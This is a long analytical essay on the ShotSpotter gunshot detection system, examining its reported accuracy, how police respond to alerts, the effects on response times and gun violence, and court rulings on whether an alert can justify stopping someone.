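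Edgeworth tested whether uneven reporting had distorted the result. It removed the customers that reported the fewest potential errors, first the bottom 5% and then the bottom 10%. In an earlier edition, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), removing the bottom 10% lowered the 2019 accuracy figure from 97.39% to 96.65%. In another test, Edgeworth assumed that the customers that reported least had reported as often as the customer at the tenth percentile, and that every extra report was a false alert. Accuracy again fell by less than one percentage point.

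These tests show that the high score is not due to a few customers who report few or no errors. But they would not reveal underreporting by most customers, and a customer at the tenth percentile still reports fewer errors than 90% of customers do. Edgeworth Economics also tried other cut-offs, which it does not list, and found no significant difference from 97%. Comparing the errors that a few cities reported to the company with those in their own police records would have been more informative.

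In its letter to the comptroller, SoundThinking cites a false positive rate of about 3% in Richland County, South Carolina, as evidence that the system is reliable. That would be a very good result, but it is six times the rate the company advertises nationally.

### What live-fire tests leave out

In a live-fire test, police fire guns at known places and times, and engineers check whether the system detects and correctly locates the shots. On the street, there is almost never a reliable record of whether, when and where a gun was fired. But a test that uses only gunfire, like the one in Pittsburgh in 2018, cannot measure how often other sounds trigger false alerts.

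Suppose that 2% of loud noises are gunshots and that the system catches all of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other noises as gunshots, 67% of its alerts are real gunshots. If it wrongly flags 5%, only 29% are. Both versions would get a perfect score on a test that included only gunshots.

SoundThinking's web page *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system* addresses testing for false alerts, but it cites no test and instead repeats the 0.5% figure from customer reports. According to the ACLU, the company also turned down a request from IPVM, a publication that researches security technology, to test the system. By contrast, Pennsylvania law requires testing and calibration of police radar guns and breathalysers.

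A convincing test would need a great many sounds other than gunfire, as the Chicago figures Max reported show. Reviewers there approved 43,060 sounds and rejected 648,332. Suppose all the rejections were correct. If only 0.5% of the alerts were false, as the company's national rate implies, reviewers wrongly approved about 215 sounds, or one in 3,000 of those that were not gunfire. If 74% of the alerts were false, they wrongly approved about 31,900, or one in 21.

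Testing the system on a hundred firecrackers would be enough to distinguish an error rate of one in 21 from one in 3,000, because at the higher rate it would almost certainly get at least one wrong. But to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 3,000, the system would have to classify about 9,000 sounds correctly in a row. Testers would also need a realistic mix of sounds, because a reviewer who can recognise firecrackers may still struggle with a nail gun echoing down an alley.

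### Why New York's contract counts missed shootings but not false alerts

When the NYPD renewed its contract in 2021, it added a performance target. ShotSpotter must detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers and locate it within 25 metres, not counting guns with silencers or of .25 calibre and below. Engineers could check this directly in a live-fire test, but in everyday use nobody has a complete list of gunshots. The contract therefore relies on the score described earlier, which is published alerts as a share of published alerts plus known misses.

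The score penalises missed shootings but not false alerts, probably because missed shootings are much easier to identify. When a caller or patrol officer reports a shooting, the police can see that no alert arrived and notify the company. After a false alert, officers usually find nothing, and they would struggle to prove to the company that nobody fired a gun. Missing a wounded person is also a worse mistake than wasting a patrol car's time. Still, the NYPD could at least have counted the alerts its officers classed as unfounded, which the formula ignores.

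SoundThinking says that its contracts guarantee 90% accuracy, with false positives and false negatives both counting as errors. Boston's 16% would break such a guarantee even if the system never missed a shooting, provided that the city had this clause and reported the errors. But the ACLU, citing Chicago's 2018 contract, says that the company's contracts set no limit on false alerts. New York's formula sets no such limit, although SoundThinking describes the city's target as more stringent than any other customer's.

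The formula may also overstate how well the system detects shootings. It counts a missed shooting only if police know it took place, but it counts every alert the company published as a detected shooting. In Manhattan in 2022, the company published 1,518 alerts, failed to detect 156 shootings and wrongly dismissed 57, which gives a score of 88%.

A fairer comparison would count only confirmed shootings, both those the system detected and those it missed. If police confirmed alerts in Manhattan at the citywide rate of 16.57%, about 252 of the 1,518 were confirmed, and the system detected 54% of the 465 confirmed shootings. Manhattan's true rate in 2022 may have been different, and the borough was the system's weakest in New York. But even if police confirmed 20% of alerts, the system detected only 59% of confirmed shootings.

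Durham's figures for serious shootings are better, though still below 90%. Someone was wounded or killed in 52 incidents in the pilot area, and ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of them. Human or system error caused eight of the 26 misses. If the other 18 were indoors or otherwise beyond what the system is meant to detect, it caught 26 of the 34 it was meant to detect, or 76%. Residents called 911 about 50 of the 52 incidents.

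SoundThinking paid New York City about $90,756 in penalties between January 2022 and June 2024, although the contract allows for more than $1.1 million a year. In the first half of 2023, the company met its 90% target in every borough, while police confirmed between 8% and 13% of its alerts.

### Estimating precision from confirmed alerts

The missing number is how often real gunfire leaves evidence that police find. Call this share *q*. If police confirm half of the alerts that gunfire caused, and never confirm a false one, then the share of alerts they confirm is half of the precision. In general:

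precision = share of alerts confirmed ÷ *q*

For June 2023 in New York, when police confirmed 13% of alerts, this gives:

| Share of real gunfire that police confirm (*q*) | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 20% | 65% |
| about 13% | 97% |

If 97% of the alerts were gunfire, police failed to confirm nearly seven of every eight real shootings they went to. That is possible, but the little evidence on how often police confirm real shootings suggests that they confirm a larger share.

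When both ShotSpotter and a 911 caller reported gunfire in Durham, police confirmed it 44% of the time. In Chicago, 49% of calls about a person shot ended with a gun-related code. If *q* were in that range in New York, precision would be between 27% and 30%. Some of the reports were probably mistaken, in which case police confirmed more than 44% or 49% of the real shootings, and precision would be lower. But shootings that prompt a call probably leave more evidence than a single shot that everyone ignores, which would make *q* lower for gunfire in general and precision higher. The second effect is probably larger.

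The Durham figures separate alerts with a matching 911 call from those without one. The following estimates assume that all 217 alerts with a call were gunfire. If gunfire that nobody called about left evidence as often as gunfire that somebody did, about 166 of the other 825 alerts were real, and overall precision was 37%. If it left evidence half as often, about 332 were real, and precision was 53%. For precision to reach 97%, police would have to have confirmed only 9% of the gunfire that nobody called about, compared with 44% when somebody called.

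One of SoundThinking's own claims is also hard to reconcile with 97%. In its letter to the comptroller, the company says 75% to 80% of New York shootings go unreported to 911, so callers report at least 20%. Under the auditors' rule, a 911 call is enough to confirm an alert. So *q* should be at least 20%, and precision in June 2023 could not have been more than 65%.

The company could dispute this conclusion using the claim, in its reply to Campaign Zero, that 80% to 90% of gunfire goes unreported. At 90%, the argument no longer sets a useful limit. But the Brookings research the company cites for this claim measures how often people call about sounds that ShotSpotter identified as gunshots. If some of those sounds were firecrackers, there was no shooting to report, and the true reporting rate for gunfire is higher than the research found.

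All of these estimates assume that police never confirm a false alert, which is unlikely when a 911 call counts as confirmation. A neighbour can mistake a firecracker for a gun just as a reviewer can, and officers may find a casing from an earlier shooting. If *h* is the share of false alerts that police wrongly confirm, the formula becomes:

precision = (share confirmed − *h*) ÷ (*q* − *h*)

If 13% of alerts are confirmed and *q* is 50%, raising *h* from 0 to 3% lowers precision from 26% to 21%. The estimates also assume that *q* is constant across months and neighbourhoods, but it probably varies, since a casing is easier to find on a lit pavement than in wet grass, and some officers search harder than others.

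To measure *q*, researchers would need a set of shootings identified without relying on the officers' search. They could install cameras at randomly chosen places in the coverage area and have people who had not seen the police reports work out what made each bang. The share of filmed shootings that police had confirmed would be *q*. The footage would also show how many alerts were for fireworks or backfiring cars, which would give a direct estimate of precision.

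A police department could learn a lot for less money by sending detectives back in daylight to the sites of a random sample of unconfirmed alerts, to look for casings, bullet holes and private camera footage. A sample of 400 would show how often a second search finds evidence that the first missed, to within about five percentage points. The NYPD says its detectives already follow up on most alerts, so the department might only need to record what they find.

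## What do police officers do with an alert?

Officers usually drive to the place, look around, find nothing they can act on and leave. The most detailed evidence comes from Chicago, because it was once ShotSpotter's largest customer and researchers have obtained years of its police records. In its order on the system, the city's police department gave each alert the same priority as a gun crime in progress and warned officers that the shooter might still be there. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) reports that officers then had to search within 25 metres of the mapped point for victims, evidence and witnesses. The search took about 20 minutes on average.

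### Whom officers stop

Officers may also stop people near the scene. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) links alerts to stops by event number. Chicago assigns a number to every police incident, and officers are supposed to copy it onto the report they write after an investigatory stop. Of the 50,176 alerts the inspector general examined, 1,056 (2.1%) shared a number with at least one stop report. Officers stopped 1,740 people after those 1,056 alerts, including seven after a single alert.

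Officers patted someone down after 825 of the 1,056 alerts (78%), arrested someone after 244 (23%) and recovered a gun after 152 (14%). One of the reports describes the kind of result police hope for. Officers heading to the scene stopped a car speeding nearby and found a loaded pistol under the driver's seat. On the way to the station, the driver kept saying that he was sorry and that no one got hurt.

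In another case, officers answering an alert for a single round saw a man walk out from the side of a building. They stopped him, patted him down because his pockets bulged, and found an open can of alcohol and a crack pipe. They arrested him for drugs, and nothing in their account connects him to a gunshot.

These figures undercount the stops. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but had an event number that matched no alert. The inspector general's staff read 72 of them, one from each covered district in each quarter. In 13, officers had responded to a particular alert but filed the stop under a different number. In ten, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for what they did during it.

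### How alerts become a fact about a neighbourhood

One of those ten reports concerns a passenger in a car parked more than 12 inches from the kerb. The officer wrote that he was patrolling an area "known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications". He saw the passenger adjust his waistband and lean forward, so he patted him down for a weapon. He found none and let the passenger go with a warning over an opened bottle of cognac. In another case, a man crossing the street swore at officers and gave them the middle finger. They noticed something heavy in his hoodie pocket, which was not a gun, but they thought it might be one because of the "many Shot Spotter alerts" and gang activity nearby.

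The inspector general's staff could identify only one arrest among the ten. The arrested man had run from officers, dropped a pistol, picked it up and thrown it onto a roof. If the sample is typical, officers cited the frequency of alerts in about 190 of the 1,366 reports, but with so few cases the true number could easily be 100 or 300.

An alert can therefore affect people who were nowhere near the sound that caused it. Suppose one block has 40 alerts in a year and police find evidence of gunfire after six of them. The other 34 were probably a mix of gunfire and fireworks, but nobody knows which were which, so all 40 stay in the count. An officer who patrols the block the next year knows it as a place with 40 reports of gunfire, without the doubt about each one, and is more suspicious of a person walking there with a heavy pocket.

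Chicago's records could not have corrected this impression. Officers closed 29,480 alerts, or 70.5% of those with a recorded outcome, under a catch-all code for "other police service", which does not show whether anyone had fired a gun. The officers who chased the man with the pistol wrote that there had been "multiple bonafide Shot Spotter events in the area", but did not explain how they knew the events were genuine.

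The department also used the alert totals officially. Analysts in its district support centres had to look for trends in the alerts and help commanders plan a response. The classifier took account of recent incidents nearby, so earlier false alerts may have influenced it too.

The count also depends on where a city puts its sensors, because gunfire and fireworks outside the coverage area produce no alerts. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024), a federally funded study, reports that 68% of the population in Kansas City's coverage area was non-white, compared with 32% citywide. In Chicago, the non-white share was 90% in the first small areas covered, compared with 51% citywide. After the system expanded to about 60% of the city's land, the share was 68%, compared with 50% citywide.

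In *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, VerBruggen concludes that cities appear to place sensors according to gun violence. Chicago's full coverage area, for example, had about 80% of the city's fatal shootings. But a good reason for placing a sensor somewhere doesn't make its alerts more accurate, and the people who live there bear the consequences of any errors.

*Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement* (2024) found that stops and arrests in Chicago clustered near both gunshot alerts and 911 calls about gunfire. In most comparisons, the pattern did not differ by race. The researchers concluded that the alerts may not add to the racial disparities that already result from the ordinary police response to gunfire.

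This comparison of alerts with 911 calls does not measure the effect of having more reports, however. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that ShotSpotter doubled the number of gunfire reports that Chicago police had to rush to. Even if an alert leads to no more stops than a 911 call, residents of covered neighbourhoods may have more encounters with police because officers come more often.

### What officers expect when they arrive

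An officer answering an alert expects to find someone with a gun but has no description of that person. Experiments on dispatch messages suggest that such expectations can be dangerous.

Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, ran such an experiment for *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*. He randomly assigned 306 active officers to hear different versions of a dispatch call. According to Forensic Magazine's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*, all three versions concerned a possible trespasser, whom the officers then faced on a large video screen while carrying laser guns. The man pulled out a phone. Among officers who had heard that he might have a gun, 62% shot him, the newspaper Inlander reports, compared with 6% of those who had heard that he appeared to be holding a phone.

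Taylor did not test gunshot alerts. His false message was about the man the officers were about to meet. An alert describes nobody, so it may affect how an officer sees any one person less, but it also gives the officer no way to rule anyone out. A 911 call about shots would create much the same expectation, and the experiment can't show whether officers react differently when the report comes from a sensor.

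Gillooly (2019) argues that a high-priority dispatch can itself prime officers to expect danger. She cites the 2009 arrest of Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr., who had been trying to unjam his own front door when a caller reported a possible break-in. Chicago's order gave every ShotSpotter alert high priority. In March 2021, an officer responding to an alert shot and killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo, and Mayor Brandon Johnson has blamed ShotSpotter for his death. This case alone does not show whether the officer would have acted differently after a 911 call.

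### The police case for alerts

Police value the system mainly because many people who hear gunfire don't call 911. Peter Chico, a Chicago alderman and former police officer, asked in WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026), "What about when there are no calls?" Chico and the city's police superintendent, Larry Snelling, say the system helped officers save lives in shootings that nobody reported.

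Police can argue for the alerts without relying on the disputed estimates of how much gunfire goes unreported. In the Wilson Center for Science and Justice evaluation of Durham, police found evidence of gunfire in 282 incidents, and 73 of these (26%) came to their attention only through ShotSpotter. Without it, police would have missed these probable shootings or learned of them later. Piza and colleagues cite similar results from two Virginia cities that used another company's system. When police found physical evidence after an alert, residents had called 911 in only 39% of cases in Hampton and 43% in Newport News.

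Some of these incidents have victims. SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate* reports that a bullet grazed a nine-year-old girl in October 2024 as she was getting ready for school. Police received an alert before anyone called 911. In May 2025, officers responding to another Detroit alert found people with gunshot wounds.

Alerts can also arrive earlier than 911 calls and give a more precise location, which gives officers a better starting point when they search for casings. Piza, Hatten and colleagues (2023) found both advantages when they matched alerts in Kansas City with calls about the same gunfire. The alerts arrived an average of 93 seconds earlier, according to SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. Half of the calls gave a location more than 72 metres from the one in the alert, and in most cases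 the two locations were on different stretches of street.

For their larger study, Piza and colleagues used GPS records from patrol cars to time officers from when a car came within 500 metres of the scene. In Kansas City, officers took an average of 267 seconds to reach the scene of an alert for shots fired, compared with 391 seconds for a 911 call. They also parked closer to the reported spot, 36 metres away instead of 55. In Chicago, the time difference was only about ten seconds (139 against 149).

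South Side Weekly compares that ten-second gap with the advantage of more than two minutes that Chicago police reported for alerts. The two figures conflict less than they appear to, because the GPS comparison leaves out everything before the last 500 metres, including the time a dispatcher needs to find a free car. But the police figure relies on officers to log their own arrival, and Topper and Ferrazares found no arrival time for about 45% of the 911 calls they studied.

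In Camden, New Jersey, police reached gunshot victims in 3.7 minutes on average when ShotSpotter sent an alert and 5.4 minutes when it didn't, according to a hospital study that SoundThinking cites. Piza and colleagues report that police drove the victim to hospital in 36% of the shootings with an alert and 4% of those reported through 911. The hospital researchers still found no significant difference in how many victims died.

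The University of Chicago Crime Lab makes the boldest claim about lives saved. According to a Star Tribune editorial, its researchers compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between police districts with and without sensors, where the neighbourhoods should be most alike. Overall, 17% of victims died, but the share was about four percentage points lower where the sensors were working. Applied to the 2,124 shootings in the covered districts in 2023, that difference would mean about 85 lives saved a year.

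The researchers estimate a roughly three in four chance that the system has this benefit. SoundThinking's chief executive cites the figure of 85 lives in the main text of his article but gives the odds only in an appendix. Chicago never used ShotSpotter to dispatch paramedics, so any lives it saved must have depended on police officers giving first aid, driving victims to hospital or calling an ambulance sooner.

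Alerts also help police collect evidence. Piza and colleagues estimate that police in Kansas City's coverage area collected 30% more ballistic evidence for the national database that links guns to shootings. In Chicago, police were 45% more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting in the coverage area. But police did not solve a larger share of shootings in either city.

Detroit's police chief, Todd Bettison, believes ShotSpotter helps solve crimes and has credited it for his department's rate of solved cases. In *Detroit police chief ShotSpotter belongs in our strategy* (Detroit Free Press, 2026), he presents it as one of several tools, alongside community groups that mediate conflicts. Ramjee and Wong (2026) point out that he has given two figures for arrests from alerts in 2025, first 256 and then 78, and that the department did not answer when they asked which was right.

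### Whether gun violence falls

Faster arrival could reduce shootings if police caught more shooters or if people feared being caught. To test this, Piza and colleagues divided each city into street segments, each covering both sides of a street between two intersections. They weighted the segments without sensors so that, as a group, they resembled the segments with sensors in past gun violence, poverty, land use and other characteristics. They then treated any gap that opened between the two groups after installation as the estimated effect of the sensors.

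In Kansas City, they found no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or gun assaults and robberies. In Chicago, the covered areas had more of all three than the comparison streets, with an average of 15.6 more fatal shootings over the study period. This difference doesn't show that the sensors caused the violence. Chicago put them in its most violent districts first, after a surge in 2016, and eventually covered the areas where four-fifths of fatal shootings took place, which left few similar streets for comparison. In a summary under the same title, Piza reports no effect on gun violence in either city.

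In Northeastern Global News' *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn't reduce crime*, Piza says that "none of those procedural benefits translated to any public safety gains." But a study of Cincinnati that Piza and colleagues review found 46% fewer gun assaults in the coverage area than in the comparison area, and SoundThinking cites a study from Winston-Salem, North Carolina, that found 24% fewer aggravated assaults and homicides. SoundThinking now describes the product as an alert and dispatch system and says it is not "a gun violence reduction tool". By that standard, it should be judged on whether it finds shootings and victims, but cities have often bought it hoping to reduce crime.

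Two studies of Detroit found partly different results. In *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, Davis and colleagues compared neighbourhoods that got sensors in March 2021 with others that got them in October 2022. Violent crime fell by 6.5% and non-violent crime rose by 8.5%, but chance could plausibly explain both changes. Neither travel times nor the share of solved cases changed significantly.

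Kinsman and colleagues (2026) also found no change in Detroit's response times. Ramjee and Wong, two of the researchers, report that police recovered a gun after 798 of the first 5,853 alerts (14%) but made an arrest after only two. It seems unlikely that officers found so many guns and arrested almost nobody, so the department may have failed to link many arrests to the alerts that led to them. The figures also predate the system's expansion, and Wong says they don't necessarily contradict the chief's.

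More important for checking alerts, Kinsman and colleagues found that residents of covered areas at first called 911 about gunshots much less often. Ramjee and Wong put the drop at 47%, while the University of Michigan's *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026) puts it at 42.1%. Calls returned to their earlier level after about a year. In Kansas City, 911 calls about gunshots were 22% lower in the coverage area than on the comparison streets, although shootings did not fall.

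Calls about gunfire in Pittsburgh fell by half after the system arrived. SoundThinking counts this in the system's favour, as evidence that police now depend on it to learn of those shootings. But residents may have stopped calling because they assumed that police already knew. If so, the system can weaken one of the few independent checks on it, because a dispatcher who sees no 911 calls about an alert has even less reason than before to suspect a false alarm.

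### What other callers wait for

In Chicago, police went to about 70 alerts a day. At 20 minutes per scene and an average of 3.35 officers, that took more than 75 hours of officers' time daily. Topper and Ferrazares studied how this affected response times to other emergencies. The city introduced ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts at different times between January 2017 and May 2018, so the researchers could compare changes in response times in districts that had just received it with changes over the same period in districts that had not.

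Topper and Ferrazares examined the most urgent category of 911 calls from 2016 to 2022. Once a district had ShotSpotter, dispatchers took about one minute longer to find an available officer, and officers arrived about two minutes later than before. The journal version of their study (2026) reports that for calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatch took 22% longer and arrival 13% longer, and that these calls were 9% less likely to end in an arrest. Dispatchers also sent police to medical emergencies nearly a minute later, which could matter if paramedics had to wait for officers to secure the scene.

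Chicago opened its district support centres at about the same time, so they are another possible cause of the delays. But the delays were worst on days with fewer officers on duty and at hours with more alerts, as one would expect if alerts were taking officers away from other calls. This is good evidence that alerts delay help for people with other emergencies. A department with spare officers would probably see smaller delays.

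Whether the extra trips are worthwhile depends on how many are to real shootings. In a Philadelphia experiment with a different company's sensors, researchers chose, partly at random, 17 camera sites to get a sensor and 17 to go without. According to Piza and colleagues, police responses to reported gunshots rose by 259% around the sensors over eight months, with no significant increase in confirmed shootings. After a similar rise in Wilmington, Delaware, the Police Foundation could not tell whether police were responding to newly discovered gunfire or false alerts.

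### After Chicago switched it off

The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* (May 2026) reported that police response times improved after Chicago turned off its sensors in September 2024, as would be expected if alerts had been delaying other calls. In beats (small patrol areas) that used to have sensors, police reached the most urgent calls not involving gunshots 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the shutdown than in the six months before. This was roughly twice the improvement elsewhere. Homicides in those beats fell by 32% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025.

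Robert Vargas, the sociologist who leads the project, told WTTW News that the system had clearly sent officers on "wild goose chases". Mayor Johnson, who had ended the contract, said the results proved that the city was doing what works.

SoundThinking raised several objections, some of them strong. The comparison set a spring and summer against an autumn and winter, when Chicago has less crime. Response times also improved by about two minutes in beats that had never had sensors, so the shutdown could account for at most 2.2 minutes of the 4.2-minute improvement. The beats with sensors had much more gun violence than the others, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Their average response times were almost equal in the month of the shutdown, and the large gap in favour of the former ShotSpotter beats opened only in December.

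The company also objects that Vargas left out gunshot calls, which ShotSpotter was supposed to help police answer faster. Vargas explained that the city's data did not always distinguish alerts from 911 calls about gunfire. Leaving out gunshot calls is reasonable for a study of delays to other emergencies, but the results therefore cannot show whether police now reach shootings more slowly or never learn of some.

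The project's site compares response times in the first nine months of 2024 with those in the same months of 2025. They fell by 2.36 minutes in the former ShotSpotter beats and by 1.10 minutes in the others. This comparison reduces the gap from 2.2 minutes to about 1.3, so SoundThinking goes too far when it accuses the project of ignoring the seasons and predicts that a year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect.

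The direction of that gap fits Topper and Ferrazares' research, but other changes could have produced it. Violent crime fell sharply in the same beats, for example, which would have freed officers with or without alerts. The fall in homicides shows that the shutdown did not bring the disaster some had warned of, but it doesn't show that the shutdown made anyone safer. It also doesn't settle the Crime Lab's claim about lives saved, because homicides can fall when fewer people are shot, even if a larger share of victims die. Researchers could check that claim by comparing the share of victims who died before and after the shutdown, in districts with and without sensors.

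Vargas told a city council committee in writing that his study was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). He still dismissed the criticisms as "not serious", and promised a causal analysis, with data and code, for August 2026.

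## Can an alert justify stopping a person?

US judges generally count an alert as one of several facts that together justify an investigatory stop, and in several leading cases they have doubted that an alert alone is enough. The other facts are often weak, such as a nearly empty street or a person who walks away. Judges have rarely asked whether the alert was correct.

For an alert to justify stopping someone, a judge has to accept two inferences. The first is that the sound was gunfire, which depends on the system's precision. The second is that the person stopped was involved in the shooting, which depends on how soon officers arrived, how many people were there and how those people behaved. Either inference can fail without the other. An alert may be correct about a shot fired in a crowd but give officers no reason to suspect any one person there. Officers may also respond to a firecracker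 and suspect the only person nearby, a man walking home, of a shooting that didn't happen.

The issue usually reaches a judge when a defendant files a motion to suppress, which asks the court to exclude evidence that police found through an unlawful stop. The prosecution then has to justify the stop using only what officers knew when they made it, so it can't rely on shell casings they found ten minutes later.

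### Two people in a parked car

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled on such a stop on 19 May 2026, in *Commonwealth v. Foster* (Dougherty, 2026). At about two in the morning on 17 September 2019, Officer Nathan Powers of the Pittsburgh police received an alert for a single gunshot near 1439 Hoffman Street. He was a block or two away when he received a second alert, for four more shots at the same address, and he estimated that he arrived 10 to 15 seconds later. He saw Jamar Foster in the driver's seat of a parked car with its headlights on, and Tiffany Towns beside him. Nobody else was on the street.

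Powers turned on his emergency lights. Foster walked towards a house, while Towns seemed to be moving around in the car and trying to grab things, "like, her purse". Powers ordered Foster to come back. The court held that this order was the stop, so nothing afterwards could help justify it. Foster kept walking until officers drew their guns, and they handcuffed him on the ground. He smelled of alcohol, and a test put his blood alcohol at 0.20%. The trial court convicted him of drunk driving and driving with a suspended licence, and sentenced him to up to 60 days in jail and six months' probation.

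The justices upheld the stop by five votes to two. Justice Kevin Dougherty, writing for the majority, relied on the combination of the late-night alerts in a residential neighbourhood, the rapid police response, the fact that Foster and Towns were the only people there, and the pair's "furtive and evasive behaviors". He accepted that each of these might not be enough alone.

Dougherty refused to count a fifth factor, the claim that this was a high-crime area. Powers had said only that the neighbourhood "has its hot spots" and that this section had been one in the past. Justice Sallie Mundy would have accepted that testimony, as she wrote in a concurring opinion in *Commonwealth v. Foster* (Mundy, 2026). The majority's position may lead prosecutors to offer more specific evidence, such as a count of past alerts on the block, which Chicago officers were already citing in their stop reports.

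SoundThinking said it was pleased that the court had recognised alerts as one factor officers may consider (Hall, 2026, *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system*).

### Why nobody tested the alerts

Dougherty began by briefly describing ShotSpotter, citing only an earlier Pennsylvania case. In his description, "experts" review sounds that may be gunfire and decide whether they are. At the suppression hearing, Powers testified that the system took 30 to 45 seconds to process a sound and notify police, and that the address was accurate to within 80 to 100 feet. But nobody presented evidence of how reliably the system detects gunshots, as Justice Christine Donohue pointed out in her dissent in *Commonwealth v. Foster* (Donohue, 2026). The reviewers may be very good at their job, but nobody has published their error rate.

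The prosecution had described the system differently, arguing that an alert deserves more trust than an anonymous tip because a tipster may lie, whereas the technology has no human element. Both descriptions make an alert sound trustworthy, since a machine has no motive to lie and an expert has presumably caught the machine's mistakes, but neither shows how often alerts are wrong.

The majority did not need to decide how reliable the alerts were, because it treated the gunfire as undisputed. On appeal, Foster argued that alerts deserved less weight, and groups supporting him, including the ACLU, called the technology faulty. The prosecution replied that Foster had waived any challenge to its accuracy, meaning he had lost the right to raise it on appeal by not raising it in the trial court. The majority did not expressly rule on waiver, but treating the gunfire as undisputed had much the same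 effect. Donohue also thought the case gave the court no opportunity to examine the system's reliability.

Later evidence indicated that the alerts were right. According to the criminal complaint, police found three spent casings on the driver's side of the car, another in Towns's purse and a matching pistol in her bag. Towns told them she had accidentally fired the gun inside the car, and that it had then malfunctioned and fired two or three more times. She pleaded guilty to carrying it without a licence. Foster testified at trial that he had heard gunshots. The majority mentioned this evidence in footnotes but said it played no part in the decision.

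The alerts had therefore led Powers to a real shooting and the right car. But by Towns's account, Foster had not fired the gun, and none of the charges against him concerned it.

### Should courts treat an alert like an anonymous tip?

Foster asked the court to apply the rules for anonymous tips. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that an unidentified caller's claim that someone has a gun does not by itself justify stopping and frisking that person. Police need some reason to believe the claim, which they can often get by finding other evidence of the crime.

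The comparison is imperfect. Unlike sensors, tipsters can lie out of spite, but they usually describe somebody, which an alert never does. In both cases, the officer is acting on a report from a source whose reliability he can't judge on the spot.

Applying the tip rules strictly would have made Foster's stop much harder to defend. Before he ordered Foster back, Powers had no 911 call, casing or victim to support the alerts, and he did not testify to hearing the shots. The prosecution argued that Foster had corroborated the alerts by walking away, but people avoid the police for many reasons, and walking away is poor evidence of what made a noise a minute earlier. The second alert did not independently confirm the first, because both came from the same company's sensors and a string of firecrackers could have set off both.

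Dougherty refused in a footnote to apply the tip rules, writing that they "unnecessarily" complicated a straightforward question. Pennsylvania's intermediate appeals court had avoided comparing alerts to tips in 2018 and again in Foster's case in 2023, because it thought other facts were enough to support the stops. Donohue also avoided the comparison because she assumed the alerts were correct.

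The federal appeals court that covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin did adopt the comparison, in *United States v. Rickmon* (Flaum, 2020). At about 4:40 one morning in July 2018, an officer in Peoria, Illinois, received an alert for two shots on a short dead-end street, and soon a second alert for three more. A dispatcher relayed reports of several cars leaving and a man running away. About five and a half minutes after the first alert, the officer stopped the only car he saw on the street. Terrill Rickmon, a passenger, had been shot in the leg. There was a pistol under his seat, and his criminal record barred him from possessing one.

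Judge Joel Flaum, writing for the majority, treated the alerts as an anonymous tip that the 911 calls had confirmed. He questioned "whether a single ShotSpotter alert would amount to reasonable suspicion". Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented, pointing out that the officer had admitted he would have stopped any car he saw on the street. Nobody had suggested that Rickmon was the shooter, and his wound made him look like a victim. The 911 calls were good evidence of gunfire but did little to connect it to his car.

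### From the gunshot to the person

Donohue found nothing that tied Foster to the shots, even assuming the Pittsburgh alerts were correct. She began with the behaviour that the majority considered suspicious. Powers had not called Towns's movements furtive or given them as a reason for suspecting Foster. The prosecutor had told the trial judge that one of the people in the car was putting something into her purse, but Powers never said that. Donohue saw nothing suspicious in a woman reaching for her purse before getting out of a car.

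The justices also disagreed about whether Foster had been avoiding the police. Powers said on cross-examination that Foster was already walking away when Powers turned on his lights. Elsewhere in his testimony, he seemed to say that Foster was still in the car. The majority resolved the conflict in the prosecution's favour, because appeal judges read the record in the light most favourable to the side that won. Donohue saw no real conflict, because Powers's answer on cross-examination had cleared up his earlier ones.

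The remaining factor was Foster's closeness to the shots, which Donohue thought the majority had exaggerated. Powers arrived 10 to 15 seconds after the second alert, but the alert came 30 to 45 seconds after the sound, so at least 40 to 60 seconds had passed since the last shot. In that time, a shooter could have left, and Foster and Towns could have arrived. Their car's headlights were still on, which would fit a car that had just parked.

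With an error of 80 to 100 feet, the shots could also have been fired near other houses. Powers could not rule out that they had come from the next block, and he did not say whether anyone was out there. Dougherty answered that a response within a minute is very fast and that courts cannot demand scientific certainty.

The delay is partly due to human review. If reviewers catch false alerts, the alerts they pass on are more likely to be gunfire, but the shooter has time to leave while the reviewers listen. Justice Rebecca Dallet had raised the same problem four years earlier in the Wisconsin case *State v. Nimmer* (Bradley, 2022). The officers in that case arrived about a minute after the alert, but the record did not show how long after the shots that was.

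Donohue contrasted a person alone in a field just after a gunshot, who very likely fired it, with one member of a concert crowd. Hoffman Street at two in the morning was more like the field, but it had houses that a shooter could have come from or gone into. Justice David Wecht joined her dissent in *Commonwealth v. Foster*, except that he would never consider an area's crime rate. He wrote that ShotSpotter can be a useful tool for investigators but cannot replace suspicion of a particular individual (Wecht, 2026). On that view, an alert is a good reason to send a patrol car, but what officers see when they arrive must justify any stop.

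Courts in Washington, D.C., have given some idea of how close a person must be to the reported gunfire, in time and place, to justify a stop. In *Funderburk v. United States* (2021), the D.C. Court of Appeals upheld the stop of Mark Funderburk at 2:20 on a December morning. Officers had heard the gunshots themselves and saw him 30 seconds later in an alley beside the address ShotSpotter had given.

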